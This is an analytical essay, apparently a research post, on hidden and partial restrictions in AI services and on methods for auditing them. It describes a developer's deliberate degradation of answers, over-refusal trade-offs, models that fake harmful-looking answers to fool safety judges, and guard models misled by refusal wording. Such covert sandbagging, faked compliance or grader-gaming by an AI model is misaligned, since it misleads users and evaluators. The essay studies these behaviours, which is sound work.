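A hidden restriction can also expand without anyone outside the company noticing, because users who felt the model had got worse wouldn't know why. Forethought points out that a company can introduce or withdraw such changes quickly and could apply them to a political party or even a single person. Governments might press the company to do this.

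Training already makes some answers less likely without notifying users, and a defender could cite this as a precedent for less visible restrictions. But everyone who uses the model gets the effects of that training, so independent testers can look for them. A restriction that acts only on certain requests or accounts may never appear in their tests.

Social networks went through a similar dispute over shadowbanning, in which a platform makes someone's posts harder to find without telling them. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that shadowbanning and hidden AI restrictions both mostly fool ordinary people, while serious offenders have the skill to notice. Both also prevent complaints, since people can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. But a shadowbanned user can ask a friend whether a post is visible, while the user of a degraded model can't ask a friend for the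 undegraded answer. A degraded answer can also lead someone to act on bad advice, which is a different harm from having a smaller audience.

### Counting the mistakes

This example uses invented numbers to compare a narrow hidden restriction with a broad visible one. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, each from a different person. The hidden restriction affects 300 requests, in line with Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic, and 60 of those are harmless. The visible one affects 3,000, of which 2,730 are harmless. Suppose also that 2% of the honest users who know about a mistake report it.

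| Per 1,000,000 requests (assumed figures) | Narrow and hidden | Broad and visible |
|---|---|---|
| Requests affected | 300 | 3,000 |
| Rightly restricted | 240 | 270 |
| Wrongly restricted | 60 | 2,730 |
| Share of restrictions that are mistakes | 20% | 91% |
| Honest users who know they were affected | 0 | 2,730 |
| Reports of mistakes | 0 | About 55 |

The hidden version makes far fewer mistakes, but each one may do more harm. Suppose a user loses five minutes to each visible mistake, reading the notice and either rewording the request or accepting the weaker model's answer. All 2,730 mistakes would then waste about 228 hours. The 60 hidden mistakes would waste as much time if each took up just under four hours. Someone who quickly discards a poor answer loses much less, while someone who spends two days debugging a degraded training script loses much more. For honest users, then, the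 hidden version is better when answers are easy to check and worse when people build on them.

The developer learns more from the visible version because about 55 people explain what they were trying to do, and their explanations can help the developer retrain the classifier. With the hidden version, the developer could read all 300 affected requests and would probably spot some of the 60 mistakes, but it would be judging the users' purposes without hearing from them.

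On the first attempt, the visible version stops 270 of the requests it is meant to stop, 30 more than the hidden version. But those 270 users know they were stopped. If more than 30 of them, or one in nine, find a wording that works, the visible version ends up stopping fewer requests than the hidden one, assuming nobody gets around the hidden one.

The count also leaves out people who avoid the service. Suppose researchers working near the border would normally send another 10,000 requests, but the hidden restriction leads them to take a tenth of those elsewhere. Those 1,000 lost requests are nearly 17 times the number of wrongly restricted ones, and the developer's figure of 300 includes none of them. A visible restriction also drives people away, especially when 91% of its interventions are mistakes, but they at least leave because of restrictions they experienced.

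Changing the assumptions could reverse the result. A developer that wants to hide a restriction should therefore be able to estimate how much harm a silent mistake causes and how many attackers would get past a visible block. Anthropic's published reasons don't include either estimate.

### What the companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published honesty rules for their models that are relevant to deliberately worse answers. Claude's constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, including Fable 5. Under it, if Claude agrees to help, it should either do its best or make clear where it is falling short. Anthropic rules out "deceptively sandbagging", meaning giving a worse answer on purpose while implying that Claude can do no better. Claude doesn't have to give its reasons for declining, but it should be open about not helping.

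The "Do not lie" section of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) states that, by default, the model should not mislead people with false statements or by withholding information that would materially change their understanding. When the model can't give a straightforward answer without revealing confidential information, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as a good answer, a refusal, a lie of omission, an outright lie, and revealing the information. An open refusal is therefore normally better than a misleading omission.

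OpenAI makes an exception for much the same reason that Anthropic gave for hiding its safeguard. In one example, a user describes mixing certain chemicals in a certain order and asks whether the model knows of any use for this. The user is trying to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon, and a refusal would confirm it. OpenAI wants the model to say it isn't aware of any use, and openly calls this a lie of omission. It reasons that although a refusal reveals only a yes or a no, a determined person could piece together the rest by asking repeatedly.

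This exception is narrower than Anthropic's safeguard was. It conceals a particular dangerous fact, and OpenAI expects questions about such facts to be extremely rare in normal use. Anthropic's safeguard weakened the model's help with whole engineering tasks, and people might spend days building on the results.

OpenAI also allows explicit instructions from OpenAI itself, a company using its API or the user to override the default. In another example, a company tells a bot named Fred to hide that it runs on GPT-4, and OpenAI approves when Fred says it isn't sure. OpenAI does warn that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. In ChatGPT and its other consumer products, it promises to be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, especially when it changes that behaviour significantly. That commits OpenAI to publishing its rules, but not to telling users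 each time one affects them. OpenAI has since revised the document, so these passages may not match its current rules.

A developer might do something to its model's answers that it forbids the model to do. One defence is that these rules cover only the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec "our formal framework for model behavior", and a router or filter is not part of the model. Similarly, if a steering vector weakens Claude's answer, Claude may still be doing the best it can, in which case it wouldn't be sandbagging in the constitution's sense.

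The defence is weaker for altered prompts, which Anthropic also listed among its methods. If Anthropic used the added text to tell Claude to give worse help while appearing to do its best, it was instructing Claude to break the constitution's rule. Anthropic hasn't published the prompts, so outsiders can't check whether it did this.

The distinction makes little difference to users, who in either case get a worse answer and believe it is the best available. Forethought considers the safeguard "plausibly" contrary to the constitution and suggests that companies apply their honesty rules to the whole service. It also proposes that they pledge not to degrade or alter answers to certain requests without disclosing it. Anthropic could have made that pledge and still run its safeguard, because the system card disclosed it. Forethought therefore adds that companies should disclose such measures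 prominently.

A developer may have good reasons to restrict a model in ways the model's own rules wouldn't. But if it exempts itself from a published honesty rule, it seems to owe its users at least a statement of the exemption next to the rule. Otherwise, people who have read the rule will trust answers that it doesn't cover.

### Side effects on the model

Weakening a model on purpose can have effects the developer didn't intend. In section 7.6 of the Fable 5 card, Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5. These copies also showed apparent distress, similar to the pattern Anthropic had called "answer thrashing" in an earlier model's card. Anthropic then began tracking signs of distress in the model's behaviour and, using probes, in its internal activations. The launched version of the safeguard caused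 no more apparent distress than the model showed without it.

The reasoning failures matter whether or not a language model can experience distress, which is uncertain. In the original card, Anthropic said it expected "minimal behavioral impact" apart from weaker help with frontier development, but the prototypes had clearly affected behavior more than that. In Section 7.6, Anthropic says the launched version didn't increase distress, but doesn't say whether it still caused reasoning failures, and gives no measurements of either. Other developers trying the same methods would need to test for both.

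Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised several concerns. Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch but doesn't say what they were. Mythos 5 preferred the later, visible version but still had some concerns about it. These statements are a reason to investigate further, but they are hard to interpret and are weak evidence about which design is better. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the card that Mythos 5 is unusually sceptical of its own reports about itself.

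### Between full notice and none

A developer could give users some information without telling everyone immediately. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* includes Fable 5's answer to a question about Anthropic's policy. The model called narrow degradation under a published rule defensible, but recommended firm limits on its scope, independent audits and perhaps notices for verified users. Fable 5 had already read press coverage of the dispute, so its opinion isn't independent evidence, though its suggestions are still worth considering.

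Notices for verified users would help the researchers who most need to know whether they can rely on an answer. The developer could tell a university laboratory when the restriction acts without giving it the restricted capability. But students, small companies and people who can't prove their identity would still get no notices. An attacker could also use a stolen account to test prompts before sending them from elsewhere. The developer could limit how many notices each account receives, but that would make the notices less useful to honest users.

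Delaying the notice would slow attacks that depend on the result of the previous attempt. With a week's delay, ten rounds of changes would take ten weeks. It wouldn't help much against the search for one line in a file, because the attacker could send ten different selections of lines at once and work out the line from which selections were flagged. Giving users only a weekly total of flagged requests would make this harder, though he could still send each selection from a separate account. For a researcher, a late notice is much better than none, since she could repeat an experiment before publishing, but a maintainer deciding whether to repair a flaw today can't wait a week.

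An outside auditor could check things that users can't. With access to the affected requests and the unrestricted model, the auditor could measure how often the restriction acts wrongly and how much worse it makes the answers. Regular audits would also show whether the restriction's scope had grown. But the auditor would have to read some customers' private requests, which those customers might reasonably dislike. Even a good audit gives only an overall error rate, so the researcher in the example above still wouldn't know whether her own comparison was sound.

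Publishing totals takes the least work of these options. Each month, a developer could report how many requests and organisations a restriction had affected, along with the error rate in a sample it had checked by hand. Anthropic's 0.03% was an estimate in a launch document, and monthly counts would have shown whether it was accurate. If the rate rose from 0.03% to 0.3%, people outside the company could ask why. But the total could stay the same while the restriction moved from one group of users to another, so the developer would also need to publish the rule behind each count and the date of every change to it.

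## Replacing refusals with partial answers

Audits and monthly counts work best when a service either restricts a request or doesn't. Partial answers are harder to count because one reply can help with most of a request and leave something out without the user noticing. OpenAI added partial answers to ChatGPT's safety training with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the model's system card, OpenAI says the change made replies safer and substantially more helpful.

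### Why OpenAI stopped relying on apparent intent

Developers had mostly trained models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, depending on what the request seemed to be for. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the post announcing the new method, opens with a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user could be planning a July 4th show, doing a school project or building explosives.

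OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier model, o3, responded to two versions of a request for the circuit settings that would set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave working figures when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it sounded more like a plan, although both versions asked for the same information.

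If a model decides whether to refuse based on how a request is worded, an attacker can get an answer by choosing innocent wording, while an honest user with clumsy wording gets nothing. For a subject like virology, the people writing the rules had to either refuse almost everything or risk giving a detailed answer to the wrong person. OpenAI decided to limit what the reply contains instead, because a general explanation is fairly safe whoever reads it, and a full working procedure is dangerous even if the person asking seems harmless.

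OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The main test is now whether a reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of common car theft methods, but not instructions. Intent still matters, but only when the user states it. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to other people.

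### How the training works

The first of the two training stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. To make the examples, OpenAI attaches the written policy for a subject to a user's prompt and has a reasoning model consult it before answering. Another model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so the model has to learn what the policy contains.

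The examples teach the model to answer harmless questions fully and restricted ones with safe completions, which give only general guidance. If the model can't safely help with any part of a request, it should still refuse openly, briefly explain why and suggest alternatives.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training strengthens those that score well. Two graders score each reply, and the reward is the product of their scores:

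r = h × s

Here s is the safety score, which runs from 0 for a severe policy violation to 1 for full compliance, with minor violations in between. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can count as helpful by doing what the user asked or by helping in another way, such as offering a safer alternative or clearly explaining a refusal.

The scores below are invented, but they show how the formula treats different replies to the pyrotechnics question.

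| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Partial answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Complete harmful answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The complete answer gets no reward, however useful it is. The bare refusal gets very little, so the model can increase its reward by finding something safe to say. But the reply with slightly too much detail gets a higher reward than the careful one, because the gain in helpfulness outweighs the small safety penalty. If the safety grader gave the more detailed reply 0.7 instead of 0.8, its reward would drop to 0.56, below that of the careful reply. The results therefore depend heavily on how strictly the grader treats minor violations.

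The formula has no separate term for telling the user that something is missing. OpenAI's definition of helpfulness includes transparent refusals, so the grader may score an answer higher for including such a notice. But if a partial answer with a notice and one without both score 0.6, the training treats them as equally good. In the example OpenAI published, GPT-5 made the restriction visible by telling the user it would not give specific figures for the circuit, then recommended the manufacturer's data and certified firing systems. This single example doesn't show how often GPT-5 tells users what it leaves out.

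### What OpenAI measured

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model. The versions differed only in their safety training, which taught one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The researchers also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those models differ in design, training data and general ability as well, so a gap between them could have several causes.

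The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, two-thirds of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. Automated graders labelled each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear in purpose). They marked each reply as safe or unsafe under OpenAI's policy, then scored only the safe replies for helpfulness, from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for the other two groups of prompts. Replies became slightly less safe for malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that sometimes favours replies with small violations. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

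Helpfulness rose in every group. In the controlled comparison, it rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point, but this is partly due to how helpfulness was scored. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice scores 2 and a useful alternative scores 3, so a model can gain two points by adding useful alternatives to its refusals, without giving the user any of what they asked for.

Another grader, which did not have OpenAI's policy, rated how harmful the unsafe replies were. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe replies, so they don't measure how often either model gave a seriously harmful answer. On the same prompts, the two controlled versions were about equally safe, and the one trained on safe completions scored roughly half a point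 higher for helpfulness.

OpenAI also hired outside reviewers to compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour, without showing them its policy.

| Human reviewers' judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other model | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

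The controlled comparison is good evidence that the new training worked better than OpenAI's older method on the kinds of messages ChatGPT receives. It is weaker evidence on whether the replies are safe enough, because OpenAI chose the prompts, wrote the policy and built the graders. OpenAI had also changed its policy on illicit behaviour, and Yuan and colleagues don't specify which version the graders applied to o3. The human reviewers are a useful check, but OpenAI recruited them for their record on office work, and they may not recognise a dangerous detail in a technical answer. Outsiders can't repeat the test on the same messages because they are private.

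The automated graders also scored only the last reply in each conversation. They didn't measure whether users noticed an omission, or whether someone could get the missing part by asking more questions. In the October 2025 addendum to GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's main measure was "not_unsafe", which checks only that a reply contains nothing the policy forbids, so a vague or mistaken reply could pass.

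### Answers that only sound harmful

A model can also withhold information by making up a false answer. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025) gives an example from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model. When asked for something dangerous, the model names two chemicals that don't exist and describes how to make them. For the user, this is much like the silent degradation that Anthropic built into Fable 5, except that here the model invents the bad answer.

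The researchers gave more than 80 models clearly harmful requests and had each model choose whether to refuse, comply or only pretend to comply. The instructions included an example of each option and an argument for it. Many models often pretended to comply, but it was hard to predict which ones would. Grok 3 was mostly honest, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often pretended to comply and GPT-5 almost never did. The researchers found no clear link between these differences and the type of training, the use of step-by-step reasoning or a general tendency to lie.

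These rates show that some models will fake an answer rather than refuse when both options are available. They don't measure how often models fake answers in ordinary use, because the instructions offered faking as an option.

The researchers also told the models to write fake answers and ran them through eight automated judges, programs that assess whether a reply is harmful. The fakes fooled all eight, including two designed to distinguish accurate instructions from useless ones. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes.

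Fake harmful answers can badly distort a safety score. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests. It refuses 80, gives harmful answers to 5, and responds to the other 15 with answers that only look harmful. A judge that counts the fakes as harmful will report a 20% attack success rate, when the true rate is 5%. If the developer then trains the model to refuse those 15 requests, the reported rate drops to 5%, but the model gives out just as much dangerous information as before. Anyone comparing scores before and after a change in refusal style needs to check whether the judge counted fake answers as harmful.

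Safe-completion training could in principle encourage such fakes, because a fake earns high marks for both safety and helpfulness if only the safety grader detects that the instructions don't work. GPT-5 very rarely produced fakes in this test, which suggests that it hadn't learned to do so.

Panfilov and colleagues could still detect many fakes by training a probe on pairs of honest and dishonest statements, then using it to read a model's activations as it answered. On three models of about 32 billion parameters, the probe flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary replies. The researchers also tested it on maths problems with harmful themes, where they could check whether an answer was wrong. The probe worked well on most of the larger models in this test but poorly on the smallest. GPT-5 did about as well by reading the models' written reasoning. Outside testers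 usually can't see a commercial model's activations or its full reasoning.

Fake answers might also help defend a model. The researchers instructed Qwen3-32B to fake its answers to harmful requests, then ran an automated attack on it. The attack soon produced replies that a judge scored as harmful, but the probe classified 96% of them as fakes. As with other hidden restrictions, the attacker no longer gets a clear signal that an attempt has failed. But Panfilov and colleagues advise against encouraging this behaviour, because it could spread to other subjects and might only delay attackers. The model would also give false instructions to any honest user it mistook for an attacker.

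### Refusal wording that misleads guard models

Automated judges can make the opposite mistake and accept a harmful reply because it contains a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in guard models, which are language models trained as classifiers. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". A guard that learns from this data may treat the wording of a refusal as proof of safety, even when the reply apologises and then gives the dangerous information.

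To test this, the researchers added one sentence, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", to harmful replies and changed nothing else. WildGuard, a guard trained on that data, originally caught 67% of the 282 harmful replies in one test set. Adding the apology at the start changed its verdict to harmless on 38% of the 282, which would leave it catching only about 30%. Three control sentences, including one about the capital of France, together changed fewer than 1% of its verdicts.

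Full refusals had a stronger effect than fragments. "I cannot" alone changed about 5% of WildGuard's verdicts. Refusals in the middle or at the end of a reply also changed verdicts. Smaller guards were generally easier to fool than larger ones from the same family. Refusals affected two of the nine guards hardly more than the control sentences did. Those two guards' training data included more varied safe replies, such as explanations of the danger and offers of other help.

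Partial answers often combine a refusal with useful content, as GPT-5's reply about pyrotechnics did. If such a reply reveals too much, a guard that relies on refusal wording may let it through. An evaluator can test for this by deleting the refusal sentence and seeing whether the grader's verdict changes.

Feng and colleagues also reduced the problem without retraining the guards, by switching off a small share of their internal components. Across seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts for refusals at the start of a reply fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, although one guard still changed its verdict in nearly 12% of cases. The guards remained about as accurate on unaltered replies. The study didn't include the reasoning models OpenAI used to grade safe completions, so it doesn't show that those scores were wrong.

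### Steering refusals towards alternatives

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) aims to make refusals more constructive without retraining the model. It uses two steering vectors. One pushes the model towards refusing, and the other pushes it towards explaining itself and suggesting an alternative. The second vector was made by comparing the model's activations when it was told to refuse in one short sentence with its activations when it was told to add a reason and a safe suggestion.

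The system adds the vectors only if a request already moves the model's activations towards refusal, so most harmless requests are unaffected. The push towards refusal is strongest at the first word and fades to nothing over 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the push towards an alternative doubles. After 128 tokens, the push towards refusal has lost half its strength and the push towards an alternative has grown by half. This is meant to make the model commit to refusing before it starts to be helpful.

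On Llama-3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the share of replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. But the share of those replies that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all replies:

| Replies to harmful requests, Llama-3.1 | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Safe alternative | 22% | 61% |
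| Unsafe reply that includes an alternative | 2% | 13% |

The number of safe alternatives nearly tripled, while unsafe replies of this kind grew about sixfold. A developer who reported only the safe alternatives would make the change look much better than it was. On Qwen2.5, which already offered alternatives about 90% of the time, steering slightly reduced the share of safe ones, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

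The early refusal seemed to help. When Kwon and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 only towards alternatives, 24.9% of the replies that offered alternatives were unsafe. OpenAI's training didn't lead to a similar increase in unsafe replies, perhaps because it penalises unsafe content directly, whereas steering mainly changes the style of the reply. But the two studies used different models, prompts and graders, so this comparison is only suggestive.

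### What users think of partial answers

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), Zheng, Hu and colleagues had 480 people in the United States rate a total of 3,840 exchanges with a chatbot. Participants read a question and an invented motive for asking it, either harmless or malicious, then a reply prepared in advance. Some replies answered fully, and others restricted the answer in one of four ways. One of these, "partial compliance", was a hidden restriction because the reply was deliberately vague and never mentioned that anything was missing.

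The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7, calculated from the effect sizes in the study.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial answer without notice | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Refusal with related information | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

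Compared with a full answer, the partial answer lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and the bare refusal lowered it by 3.45. The type of reply also explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it. The user's motive explained less than 0.1%, so participants playing a malicious user judged the replies much as others did.

Participants rated the partial answer as slightly more transparent than a refusal that included an explanation, even though the partial answer was written to conceal the omission. They hadn't seen the full answer, so they could only rate how open the reply seemed. They also thought the partial answer had mostly done what they asked. High transparency ratings are therefore poor evidence that users know what they are missing.

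The study probably makes partial answers look less harmful than they would be in practice. Many of the questions were mild, such as how vaccines work or what benefits a balanced diet has, and a vague answer to these may leave out little useful information. Participants also didn't have to use the answers. A maintainer who relied on a vague reply to repair his software might rate it much lower a week later.

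Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general approach to designing restrictions, but they didn't test a partial answer with a notice that it was partial. The closest condition they tested was a refusal with related information, which scored 1.33 points lower for satisfaction than the unannounced partial answer. The open refusal may have caused this gap, or the reply may have contained less of what people wanted. Adding one sentence of notice to the same partial answers would help separate these explanations. If the notice does lower satisfaction, a developer who trains a model on user ratings will push it to leave the notice out.

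### How to score a partial answer

A grader that marks replies only as safe or unsafe can give the same mark to an honest partial answer, a vague evasion and a convincing fake. To tell them apart, an evaluator first needs to know what a full answer would contain. An expert in the subject can list these contents before anyone looks at the replies, so that the evaluator doesn't overlook what is missing from a fluent one.

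Suppose the maintainer from the earlier example pastes in his crash report. The table compares three invented replies with the expert's list.

| Part of a full answer | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of error | Given | Given | Given |
| How serious it is | Given | Given | Wrong |
| How to repair it | Given | Given | Given |
| How to check whether attackers can reach the flaw | Left out, with notice | Left out, no notice | Left out, no notice |
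| A working attack | Left out, with notice | Left out, no notice | Fake |

None of the replies gives the maintainer a working attack, so a well-informed grader would mark all three as safe. Replies A and B contain the same information about the crash, but only A tells him to look elsewhere for the rest. Reply C is the worst for him, because its fake attack may lead him to leave a serious flaw open. A less careful grader might also mistake the fake attack for a real one and mark C as unsafe.

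The evaluator should also ask whether each omission was necessary. Leaving out the working attack has a clear safety purpose, but the maintainer needs to know whether attackers can reach the flaw. If the model could have explained that without helping an attacker much, replies A and B are both too restrictive, although the notice in A makes the mistake easier to find and report.

A notice is only useful if it is specific. A maintainer who reads "I've left out how to turn this crash into an attack" can judge what he has. A general warning that answers may be incomplete doesn't help him do that, especially if it appears under every reply. The evaluator can test a notice by showing people the reply and asking them what is missing. This would measure whether they know what was left out, which the transparency ratings in Zheng and colleagues' study could not.

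Finally, the evaluator has to look at several replies together. If a dangerous procedure has six steps and a model reveals at most two per reply, three well-chosen questions could produce the whole procedure. Each reply may be harmless on its own, so an evaluator who scored them separately would pass all three.

A better test is to split a harmful task into smaller questions and put them to the model, once in a single conversation and once in separate ones. An expert then tries to complete the task from the combined replies, since fragments that look dangerous may not fit together. Repeating the test with a version of the model that refuses openly would show how much the partial answers added. For honest users, the evaluator can check whether the maintainer could finish his repair from the combined replies while the expert still couldn't build the attack.

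## Testing a service for restrictions it does not announce

In the tests for partial answers, the evaluator already knows about the restriction. An outside auditor may only suspect that a service gives worse help on one subject. The users who discovered ChatGPT's safety router could find another model's name in their data. With silent degradation, the auditor has only the replies and has to show that they are worse than they would be without the restriction.

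### Matched pairs of prompts

An auditor can send the service pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in the suspected topic. For Fable 5's original safeguard, one prompt might ask for a faster version of a program that trains a language model on 64 machines, and the other for a faster version of a program that runs a weather simulation on 64 machines. If both programs have the same length and bottleneck, the auditor can run the code the model returns and count a success whenever it works and is at least twice as fast as the original.

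Paired prompts often differ in more than their topic. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which studies whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like a test, includes a scoring guide for this problem. Reviewers mark a pair down if one prompt asks for a single example and the other for a list, or if the prompts call for different formats or address different readers. They also mark it down if one prompt asks how to do something and the other why it is dangerous, or if the prompts name different things in a way that affects the answer. The researchers commit in advance to separate analyses of all the pairs they keep, those scoring at least 4, and those scoring 5. This stops them from choosing whichever set shows an effect.

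An audit of a topic can't fully follow the rule about names, because the topic has to change. A difference in results may only mean that the model is better at weather simulations, so the auditor also needs a reference deployment, which is a copy of the same model running without the suspected restriction. The figures below are invented.

| Success rate | Weather simulation | Language-model training | Fall |
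|---|---|---|---|
| Service under test | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Reference deployment | 78% | 75% | 3 points |

Three of the ten points reflect the difficulty of the task, so the suspected restriction accounts for about seven.

For an open-weight model, the auditor can run a reference copy on their own machines and compare it with the service. This comparison finds only the restrictions that the service adds. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research on R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. That research found differences between the cloud service and local copies, but also found that models distilled from R1 inherited its censorship. DeepSeek therefore probably built part of the censorship into the weights, so a local copy would have it too.

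For a closed model, the best reference is a trusted access version such as Mythos 5, which few outsiders can use. An auditor without access can use another company's model to estimate how hard each prompt is, but that model may have different strengths. If someone saved the closed model's replies from before the suspected change, those are a better reference than the other model's.

The auditor should send both halves of each pair at about the same time, in random order and in new conversations, so that an update or a busy server affects both. Using several accounts for each half is also safer, because if one account sends all the prompts, account-wide measures such as OpenAI's temporary extra checks could restrict the comparison prompts too and hide the gap.

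Graders shouldn't know which service wrote a reply or which topic is under suspicion. The auditor can remove model names and notices, but the content can still reveal the topic, as when a grader sees that a program trains a language model, so automatic tests are better where they exist. If another model grades the replies, the auditor needs to check its grades. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on the user's device, a second judge agreed with the first 88% of the time.

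That audit's logs don't include the model build or operating system version, so nobody can be sure which version produced the failures. An auditor should therefore save the time, account, app or API version, settings, full prompt and raw reply for each run, along with any model name or usage record returned with the reply.

### How many runs an audit needs

Models give different replies to the same prompt, so a few bad ones prove little. Suppose the model succeeds on 80% of the comparison prompts and the restriction lowers this to 75% on the suspected topic. An auditor might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

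n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. With these rates, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.05², or about 1,100 runs in each group.

If the auditor guesses the topic too broadly and only a tenth of the prompts trigger the restriction, the average success rate falls by half a point, from 80% to 79.5%. This is a tenth of the fall if every prompt triggered it, so each group needs nearly a hundred times as many runs, about 101,000.

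Testing with ordinary traffic is impractical if the restriction is narrow. If a restriction affected 0.03% of traffic, Anthropic's estimate for its hidden safeguard, and lowered the success rate on those requests by five percentage points, an auditor sending typical requests would need about 11 billion runs in each group to detect it. If every prompt in the suspect group triggered the restriction, the auditor would need only 1,100 runs in each group. Finding prompts that trigger the restriction therefore helps far more than adding runs.

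Pairing can reduce the number further. McNemar's test, which *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence* uses for its power calculations, counts only the pairs in which the model succeeds on one prompt and fails on the other. If that happens in 15% of pairs and the fall in success rate is still five points, about 470 pairs are enough. Pairing helps because the model tends to fail on both prompts in a hard pair. If the results on the two prompts are independent, pairing doesn't help and the number goes back to about 1,100.

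Other complications push the number up:

- Repeating a prompt gives less information than writing a new one. If 110 prompts run ten times each and the correlation between repeats is 0.3, the 1,100 runs are worth only about 300 independent ones.
- Grading errors shrink the difference. If graders wrongly mark 6% of successes as failures and 6% of failures as successes, a five-point fall looks like 4.4 points and each group needs about 1,550 runs.
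- The comparison with a reference deployment has four groups, each with its own random error. Detecting an extra fall of five points takes about 2,100 runs in every group.

An auditor who doesn't know which topic is restricted may test many. If the service restricts nothing, testing 20 topics at the 5% level still gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor can set a stricter threshold for each topic, or use the first round only to find topics that stand out and then test those again on new prompts.

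### Counting omissions and false statements

Success rates work well for code but badly for questions about history or politics, where a fluent reply can leave out the main event. Researchers who study censorship in Chinese models have had to measure such omissions, because many of those models answer sensitive questions without giving the sensitive facts.

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 political questions to models from China and from elsewhere. They measured refusals, the length of replies and inaccuracy separately. The Chinese models refused much more often and gave shorter, less accurate replies. The gaps shrank on less sensitive questions, which suggests that differences in technology or markets can't fully explain them. If the Chinese models were simply weaker, they should have done about as badly on those questions.

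According to the supplement, Pan and Xu wrote the questions in June 2023, used 30 less sensitive questions for comparison, and repeated some counts without refusals. Refusals are short and contain no false statements, so including them would distort the averages for length and false statements.

Separate counts are especially useful when a service moves from refusals to less visible restrictions. This table uses invented figures for 100 sensitive questions.

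| Result | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 40 | 10 |
| Left out a key fact | 10 | 35 |
| Stated something false | 5 | 10 |
| Complete and accurate | 45 | 45 |

The number of complete answers does not increase, and users get five more false ones. An auditor who counted only refusals would miss this and conclude that the service had removed three-quarters of its restrictions. Among the questions the service answers, the share of replies with a key omission rises from 17% to 39%. Part of that rise may come from the questions it used to refuse, which were probably the most sensitive, so the auditor should also compare the results for each question before and after the change.

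Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, use "hard censorship" for refusals and error messages and "soft censorship" for leaving out or playing down important facts. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures in the six official UN languages. All the models showed some censorship, mostly suited to the developer's home audience. Models rarely showed both forms, so an audit that counts only refusals could miss almost all of a model's censorship. An English-only audit could also miss a restriction meant for Russian or Chinese speakers.

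To count omissions, the auditor needs a list of what a full answer contains, as when scoring partial answers. Archives of censored material can help. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, took several of its test images from China Digital Times, which preserves material removed from the Chinese internet.

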